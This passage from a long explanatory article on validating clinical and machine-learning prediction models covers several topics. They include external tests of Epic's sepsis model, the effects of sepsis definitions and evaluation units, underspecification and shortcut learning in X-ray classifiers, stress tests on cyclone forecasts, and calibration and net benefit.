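| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
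| Alerts to check per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The first version, scored on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second was better at every site. This is much more informative than comparing 0.82 with the 0.63 from 2021, because the definition of sepsis and the range of patients both changed in between. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, fall within the range across the four sites.

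A hospital would still make serious errors if it copied another's alert threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch well under 60% of cases in Michigan, where catching 60% takes a threshold of 14. The AUC is also a poor guide to how many alerts are false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, and the detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had it.

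The 60% also excludes some sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught 42% of all cases.

The alerts were live during the study, which could have inflated the results, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. This effect is probably small, since Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change after the switch to version 2, and the first version had already been triggering alerts at all four sites.

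### Which definition, and which unit?

American hospitals use several definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored version 2 against three of them, using the same patients and predictions. The model was trained on Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. SEP-1 is used for reporting on hospital quality. The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health surveillance, also requires sustained antibiotic treatment. The last column of the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, averaged over different thresholds.

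| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The choice of sepsis definition changed the AUC by 0.09, almost as much as it varied across Wong and colleagues' four sites. SEP-1 gave the highest AUC and Sepsis-3 the highest precision.

Whether an evaluation counts each patient once or each prediction separately can matter even more. A model that updates its score every 15 minutes makes hundreds of predictions for a patient who stays several days. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 both ways, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston.

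The patient-level result used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. For each hour of a stay, the prediction-level result used the highest score of the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to avoid overloading staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53.

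The patient-level method selects scores by looking back from the moment sepsis began, which no clinician can do. It also discards any false alarms that a sepsis patient set off before the eight-hour window. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, so they had little time to set off an alarm.

However, the AUC of 0.62 looks worse partly because of how Tuttle and colleagues calculated it. They compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so the model got no credit for scoring patients higher at the start of a stay, when the risk is highest (72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours). Wong and colleagues also scored single predictions, looking four hours ahead, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86, which is 0.03 to 0.07 below their patient-level figures.

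The right unit of evaluation depends on how the hospital uses the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list once, the patient-level result matters. If every high score interrupts a nurse, the nurse will notice the number of false alerts per true alert.

### Models that failed on other trials

Psychiatrists would like to predict which patients will respond to a drug. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, using data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They used 217 inputs to predict whether the symptoms of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks. The main method was again a penalised regression. The results are in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among patients who went into remission and the accuracy among those who did not, so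 0.5 is chance.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the training data | 0.72 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

Predictions beat chance in only three of the 20 pairings of one trial with another. Random forests showed the same pattern and overfitted the training data even more. The trials were well run and shared a sponsor, diagnosis and symptom scale, so generalising to ordinary clinics would probably be even harder.

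The cross-validated 0.60 may be a little high. Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 settings of the penalties and reported the cross-validated performance of the best one, without an outer loop to correct for that choice. Some of the fall from 0.60 to 0.54 could therefore come from this selection rather than from moving to another trial.

### A sepsis model that transferred

Duke Health in North Carolina developed the Sepsis Watch model for its own hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four. A model can evidently still rank patients well after moving from an academic centre to a community one.

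This result is less impressive than a comparison with Epic's 0.63 suggests, because sepsis models do best in emergency departments. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 there for Epic's second version, even when they scored single predictions. The precision-recall area at the four Summa sites was also only 0.177 to 0.252, so most alerts would still be false at most thresholds.

### How often do researchers test elsewhere, and how large is the drop?

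Most researchers never test their models on outside data. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies that built models for intensive care patients, and only 14 had done so. Of the 169 studies of chronic kidney disease reviewed in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026), 17 had tested their models in another region or institution, and four on an independent cohort.

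Ten of the studies in Shi and colleagues' review allow a comparison of AUC on internal and external data. The median drop was about 0.04, after averaging the results of any study that reported several. The drop was about 0.1 or more in three studies, and the largest was 0.13. Two studies showed no drop, but one of these also reported a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, which can't come from the same test as its AUC of 0.94.

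The review by Patel and colleagues compares a vendor's own figures with results from outside hospitals.

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of inpatients | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death within the period for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
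| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Half of the models lost 0.03 or less, and the other half lost more than 0.1. Average drops need careful reading because they can partly reflect which patients were studied, as the end-of-life figure shows. Two of its three studies covered only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82. Cancer patients who are all seriously ill are harder to tell apart by risk. These reviews cover kidney disease and one company's products, so they don't show the typical drop in other fields. Researchers who expect a bad result may also be less likely to run or publish the test.

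### Overfitting or a harder mix of patients?

A model's AUC can be lower at a new hospital even when its predictions are just as accurate, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank. Suppose that half of one hospital's patients have a 5% risk of the outcome and the other half a 45% risk. A model that predicts each patient's risk exactly has an AUC of 0.77. At a second hospital, half the patients have a 15% risk and half a 35% risk. The outcome is equally common at both hospitals, at 25%, and the model still predicts each risk exactly, but its AUC is 0.63.

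The same effect occurs in real hospitals. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. For single predictions eight hours ahead, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

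This probably accounts for much of the spread between Wong and colleagues' sites, where the two systems with the highest AUCs also had the shortest visits. The model had been retrained at every site, so poor transfer is a less likely explanation. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern for version 1 at nine hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Patel and colleagues report AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for these hospitals. A change in outcome frequency alone would not have affected the AUC, so the sicker patients must also have differed in their inputs or in how those inputs related to sepsis.

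Testers can separate the causes of a drop in steps:

1. Compare the AUC on the training data with the AUC on new cases from the same source, using a test set or properly nested cross-validation. This gap measures overfitting.
2. Calculate the AUC that the model would have in each population if its predicted risks were exactly right. The difference between the two populations estimates the effect of patient mix.
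3. Subtract that difference from the total drop between the original test and the external one. What remains reflects a changed link between inputs and outcomes, a change in how hospitals record them, or patterns that the model learned too specifically from one source.
4. If there are enough local cases, train a new model on them. If it does no better than the old one, the outcome is hard to predict there with those inputs.

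The calculation in step 2 needs only the predicted risks $p_i$. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{expected}} = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} p_i(1-p_j)\,\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j]}{\sum_{i \ne j} p_i(1-p_j)}$$

where each pair of patients counts in proportion to the chance that the first has the outcome and the second does not. If the AUC in the example above had fallen from 0.77 to 0.60, patient mix would explain 0.14 of the drop and other causes the remaining 0.03. The method is only as good as the predicted risks. An overfitted model gives risks that are too extreme, which distorts the expected AUC in both populations.

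Chekroud and colleagues suspected that their trials differed too much from one another. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025), Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues tested another explanation, that 217 inputs were too many for so few patients. They pooled 18 trials and split the patients at random, so that differences between trials could not matter. With 33 inputs, mostly the initial symptom ratings, a random forest had a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Adding 104 columns of noise, to match the number of inputs that Chekroud and colleagues had given their forest, cut this to 0.53. For the penalised regression, 184 noise columns cut it from 0.58 to 0.54, so overfitting alone was enough to reproduce the failure.

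Hieronymus and colleagues then held out whole trials, using a combination of five kinds of model trained on more than 4,000 patients. For 16 of the 18 trials, accuracy was within the range expected from random splits of the same size, so the differences between trials had little effect on accuracy. On three further trials, balanced accuracy was 0.68. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* also reports models that transferred between two groups of patients with psychosis, with balanced accuracies of about 0.64 to 0.66. Hieronymus and colleagues concede that their accuracy is far from clinically useful and that they have not ruled out an effect of differences between trials. Their result still changes the remedy, because trials that differ too much would call for data from more settings, while overfitting calls for fewer inputs or more patients.

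Simpler models may also transfer better. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) transferred models for intensive care patients between a hospital in Dresden and an American database. Models of low or medium complexity, such as those that add up one curve per input, kept significantly more of their accuracy than complex ones. Complex models did better only when a hospital had a large data set of its own to train on. The study covers just two sources, but it fits the view that flexible models learn one hospital's practices as well as facts about disease.

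### Is any model ever validated?

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no number of external tests can permanently validate a model, because patients and the way hospitals measure inputs and outcomes vary between places and over time. They want researchers to expect accuracy to vary and to measure how much. The Epic case supports their argument. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.85 or 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis, and the threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

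A hospital still has to decide whether to use the model, and the argument does not make all models equally doubtful. Version 2 beat version 1 at all four sites, which is a good reason for a fifth hospital to prefer it. The four AUCs also give that hospital a rough idea of what to expect. If AUCs vary roughly normally across sites, the lower end of a 95% prediction interval for a new site is about 0.71. That interval is too wide to decide on, but it is a good reason to run a local test.

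A local test is usually feasible. Michigan collected 1,345 cases of sepsis in four months, more than three times the 408 events that Riley and colleagues required in their covid-19 example. A hospital with 10,000 visits a year and a sepsis rate of 3% would need about 16 months to collect 408 cases, and by then its patients or its laboratory may have changed. It has to rely more on results from hospitals with the same definition of sepsis, the same unit of scoring and a comparable share of patients who go home the same day.

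A model can be useful at one hospital even if it doesn't work at others. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that large health systems build models on their own patients, test them on later patients and use them only there. This approach gives up on a single model for all hospitals, and it leaves shifts over time as the main risk. Calling a model "validated" then means that it was tested for a named hospital, outcome and period, a claim that someone can check and that eventually goes out of date.

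## Do models with the same test score behave the same?

A test score is an average, so it doesn't show how well a model does on any particular kind of case. Two models that are each right on 90% of the test cases may disagree on as many as 20% of them. Their error rates will still be about equal on cases like those in the test set, but they may behave quite differently on unfamiliar cases, and their test scores give no reason to prefer either.

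D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed.

### Many models, one fit

An epidemic gives a simple example. Suppose each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so the early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ fits the counts exactly as well as $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The share of the population infected at the peak is

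$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. Holding out some of the early days as a test set wouldn't help, because both pairs predict those days equally well. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would.

The problem also affects simple models on real data. D'Amour and colleagues predicted eye pressure from genetic variants with linear models. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so modellers usually keep one variant from each cluster. The team built 1,000 models that differed in which variants they kept. All had similar errors on British test cases, but their errors varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the British test set would have been almost no help in finding one that predicted well for the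 other participants.

When models trained in the same way perform very differently on a new population, it is a sign of underspecification. If the only problem were a mismatch between the training data and that population, the models should fail in the same way.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also adapted BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, to ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how they drew the starting weights for this stage. They then tested every copy on artificially corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

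| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | BiT: average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. BiT, a bigger network trained on more data, was much more accurate on every altered set, but its copies still varied, so the outcome of a single training run remained unpredictable.

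Even copies with equal scores often made different predictions. For object types found in both collections, the predictions of two ResNet-50 copies differed on 24.5% of ordinary images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images.

The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The difference was significant (p = 0.007) in a test that allowed for the new camera's small sample of 287 images. For a skin-condition classifier, D'Amour and colleagues checked four skin types and found unusual variation in one (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

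They also trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using three network designs and five random seeds for each. The networks had similar test scores. When the team shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and differed more. For two networks with the same design but different seeds, the alerts that changed were mostly for different patients. A network trained without time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test, so the modellers could have removed this cue.

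### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a cue that is correlated with the outcome in the training data for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found one after noticing a suspiciously high score. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from both sources combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients when each group was tested alone.

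The combined score was higher because, in nearly three quarters of the patient pairs used to calculate the AUC, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Maps of the regions that most influenced its predictions highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. The token wasn't essential, because most regions of an NIH image were enough by themselves to identify the source.

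To test whether networks would exploit this difference, they then built five training sets that each had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but with the cases divided differently between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC on patients from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
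| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored higher on the internal test when the hospital an image came from was a better predictor of the diagnosis. Its scores on the Indiana images did not rise with the internal score, though they are less certain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a more extreme case. Several published models had been trained on COVID-19 images from one collection and healthy images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in the same way lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models did no better, and counting patients as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of the disease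 didn't close the gap either.

They looked for the cues in three ways:

1. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, highlighted left-right markers, arrows and image edges as well as the lungs.
2. A pair of image-generating networks learned to turn healthy X-rays into COVID-19 ones and back. They altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and borders.
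3. The team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, no more than four had as large an effect.

The third step is the most convincing because it changes the suspected cue and measures what happens.

In both X-ray studies the shortcut raised the internal test score, so choosing models by that score would favour the ones that used it. In the kidney example, by contrast, ignoring the cue did not lower the score.

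An external test can miss a shortcut too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original one. If either is related to COVID-19 at both places, a model can pass the external test without detecting the disease. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube may score well at every hospital and still miss undiagnosed patients.

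### Stress tests

A stress test scores a model on cases chosen to check a specific requirement. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: scores by subgroup, tests on deliberately shifted data, and comparisons of paired cases.

A team can score a model by subgroup without new data if it has recorded which group each case belongs to. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model, predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models. It did worse than them on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Scores for small subgroups are imprecise: with 109 cases, the size of the smallest skin-type group in D'Amour and colleagues' test, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. A team that checks 20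 subgroups should also expect one or two to look bad by chance.

In a shifted test, the tester changes the test cases in a way that should not affect the right answer, as with the pixelated images and the altered hospital records. The test is valid only if the right answer really does stay the same. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies a little over the day, so changing the times in the hospital records isn't perfectly neutral.

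Paired cases differ in one feature, so any change in the output is due to that feature. D'Amour and colleagues had language models score the similarity of sentence pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", then replaced "woman" with "man" and measured how much the score changed. They did this for many professions with 100 models that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between the change in score and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, while ordinary test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Like the marker swap, this test needs no labels, only a judgement about how the output should change.

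D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between results on different stress tests, so passing one is weak evidence that a model will pass another. Testers therefore have to base the tests on the model's intended use. If they also use the results to choose between models, they need new stress tests for the final check.

### Withholding the strongest storms

A fourth kind of stress test removes the most extreme cases from the training data, retrains the model, and tests it on them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They trained it on five versions of the weather record for 1979 to 2015:

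- the full record
- the record without any moment when a tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5 was active, which removed 25% of the data
- the record with a random 25% removed, but with all the strong cyclones kept
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five copies of the model on each version of the training data, with different seeds. Each of the 25 copies took about a week to train on four high-end processors. They then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, and all 20 fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The training data without strong cyclones contained no tropical pressure below 988 hPa.

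The first three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of strong ones. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and randomly reduced versions reached pressures below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa, which would have meant a moderate storm instead of a devastating one. When a forecast began with a very strong cyclone, this version predicted that it would weaken. The smaller amount of data was not the cause, because the randomly reduced version also predicted a strong storm.

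The models could transfer what they had learned between oceans. Those trained without strong Pacific cyclones still forecast them, and did about as well as the full version on three of 13 storms. Strong storms outside the tropics, which also have very low pressure, didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme, and they describe extending the result to other models as speculation. AI cyclone forecasts have since improved a great deal. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which has run live since June 2025. It was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data, and it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 cyclones and found that the two in operational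 use outperformed a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than globally. These results show that AI models can forecast strong storms when the training data include enough of them, but not how well they would forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

The same test would work for other models. For example, a lender could remove the worst recession from its training data, retrain the model, and see whether it predicts the defaults in those years.

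### Is cross-validation insufficient?

In *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Keevers (2019) argues that cross-validation checks whether a model is consistent with its data but cannot check the data themselves. The report lists 17 problems that can undermine cross-validation. Many require better test data, but some depend on judgements that can't be made from any test set.

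| Problem | Keevers's example | What would deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Related cases | Pupils in the same school | Test data from schools that are missing from training |
| A changing world | Google Flu Trends matched official flu figures in 2007 but got the timing and size of outbreaks wrong between 2009 and 2012 | Test data from later periods |
| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images | Better labels, if experts agree on the right answer |
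| Models that the data can't tell apart | All the fertilised plots are sunny and all the others are dark | New data from plots that break the link |
| The wrong target | National output as a stand-in for the state of the economy | Judgement about what matters |
| Deliberate attack | Tape that makes a stop sign look like a speed limit sign to a classifier | Attack tests, and judgement about what attackers might try next |
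| Cause and correlation | A treatment that looks better overall but worse for men and for women separately | An experiment, or assumptions about causes |

Keevers is right about ordinary cross-validation with random folds, but the first four problems are mostly arguments for using different data. The fertiliser example is another case of underspecification. No random split can separate the effects of sun and fertiliser, but data from a few fertilised plots in the shade could. Someone has to suspect the problem before collecting those data, so this approach also requires judgement.

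A model can predict national output perfectly and still be useless to someone who cares about unemployment. An attacker can study the defences and respond to them, so past attacks are not a random sample of future ones.

Cross-validation depends less on a clear score than on whether the test conditions match those in which people will use the model. Keevers's claim that it works well for games like chess and Go, where everyone agrees on the score, is therefore too generous. The same report describes a system that played the video game *Breakout* expertly until someone moved the paddle slightly, even though the score was as clear as before.

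### What explanation methods add

Explanation methods try to show which inputs a model relied on. DeGrave and colleagues used one called Expected Gradients. It changes a reference image $x'$ gradually into the image of interest $x$, records how strongly the output $f$ responds to each pixel along the way, and averages over many reference images:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

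where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the change has gone. A large $\phi_i$ means that pixel $i$ moved the output a lot compared with the reference images. It doesn't say why. A bright patch over the lungs could reflect signs of disease or a difference in how a hospital processes its images.

In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that heat maps highlighted the same regions that radiologists consider important, yet experiments showed that the data were still biased. Zech and colleagues found that clues to which hospital an image came from were spread across most of the image, so a heat map would have little to highlight.

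Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods in 2022 by training models to rely on planted cues. The explanations were ineffective at revealing cues the user didn't already know about, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also falsely indicated that a model relied on a cue.

DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their own study supports a more limited role, since the maps only suggested that the markers mattered and swapping the markers confirmed it. Janizek, a member of the team, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems show up only across many. An explanation that looks wrong is therefore a good reason to run a paired test, but one that looks right is weak evidence that the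 model is sound.

Another approach is to look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained classifiers to detect particular cues and applied them to four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists assembled, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis. The three collections that medical professionals curated showed no such shortcuts. This method can find only the cues that researchers choose to test for.

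### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A model can also carry a check that warns users when an input is unlike its training data. The simplest version flags any value outside the training range, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account:

$$d^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Suppose two blood measurements have a correlation of 0.9. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a $d^2$ of 4.2, which is unremarkable. A patient who is two above on one and two below on the other has a $d^2$ of 80, although each value is equally common by itself. The team can set the threshold so that the check flags, say, 1% of ordinary held-out cases. For images, modellers usually calculate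 the distance from a network's internal activations, because single pixels mean little.

Another method is to train several copies of a model with different seeds and flag the inputs on which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues note that such ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs well, and their ResNet-50 copies disagreed about twice as often on ObjectNet as on comparable ordinary images.

The cyclone experiment shows how both methods can fail. All five copies trained without strong cyclones underestimated Hurricane Lee, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Copies trained on the same data can make the same errors where that data has gaps. A range check on global air pressure would have found nothing unusual, because storms outside the tropics had produced equally low values. Only a check on tropical pressure would have flagged the cyclones that were already strong when the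 forecast began.

Even that check would have missed the error for cyclones that were still weak when the forecasts began. Their starting conditions were within the training range, and the forecasts stayed close to that range while the real storms went far beyond it. Forecasters would have learned of the error only from new observations or a different kind of model.

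## Which measurements should a validation report?

Anyone who has to act on a prediction needs several measurements, but validation studies often lead with one, usually an error rate or an AUC. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for a condition that 2% of them have, and treats everyone whose predicted risk is 10% or more. The model flags 80% of the people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the healthy people unflagged (its specificity).

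| | Has the condition | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are right, so the positive predictive value is 14%. Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows when the alarm goes off. The doctor needs to know how likely the alarm is to be right, which the positive predictive value measures. As with the sepsis alerts, this value is low because the condition is rare.

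The model's accuracy is 89.8%, lower than the 98% achieved by flagging no one, because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined 32 measures and assessed whether each is "proper", meaning that a model with exactly the right probabilities gets the best expected score. Accuracy is proper only when the threshold for acting is 50%. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is popular for rare outcomes, is proper only when the threshold equals the share of people with the condition. F1 also ignores the healthy people whom the model correctly did not flag.

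Van Calster and colleagues oppose replacing the AUC with the precision-recall area for rare conditions, as some researchers want to do. Unlike the AUC, the precision-recall area changes with the frequency of the condition, so it mixes the quality of the ranking with a property of the population. But they accept that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

### Calibration

If a model is calibrated, about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have the condition. If the model in the example gave its 114 flagged people an average risk of 30%, it would predict 34 cases among them, more than twice the 16 that occurred. A patient told that their risk was 30% would be misinformed, even if the model ranked people well.

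Testers can summarise miscalibration with a logistic regression of the real outcomes on the model's own predictions $\hat{p}$:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

The fitted $b$ is the calibration slope. The calibration intercept is the value of $a$ fitted with $b$ fixed at 1. A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk on average. If $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, the predictions are too extreme. A predicted risk of 90% then corresponds to a real risk of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% to a real risk of 25%.

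Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later team tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUC was 0.91, so the model ranked the women well. The slope was 0.93, close to ideal. But the intercept was 0.81, and 23% more women had malignant tumours than the model predicted. An intercept of 0.81 means the actual odds were about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 20%.

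Recalibration, which replaces each prediction with the fitted value from the regression above, fixes this without changing the order of the predictions or the AUC. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities improved but its accuracy and F1 score fell markedly. The higher predicted risks put more women over the 10% threshold, so the model caught more cancers but raised more false alarms, and accuracy gives the two equal weight. They fitted the correction to the same 894 women, so measuring the recalibrated model's performance would require new patients.

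The intercept and slope can both look fine while the model overestimates risk in one range and underestimates it in another. A calibration plot reveals this by plotting observed frequency against predicted risk, either for groups of people with similar predictions or as a smooth curve. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot, with confidence intervals, to single-number summaries such as the expected calibration error, which depends on how testers form the groups and doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low. They also advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow significance test, which can easily miss serious miscalibration in a small study and can reject a model over a trivial error in a huge one.

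Many studies skip calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, an October 2026 review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in nine of 45 studies.

### Net benefit

Whether 16 true alarms are worth 98 false ones depends on what the treatment does to people. Net benefit puts that judgement into the score through the threshold probability $t$, the risk at which a person would be indifferent between treatment and no treatment. At that risk, treatment brings a benefit $B$ with probability $t$ and a harm $H$ with probability $1-t$, and the two balance:

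$$tB = (1-t)H, \qquad \frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

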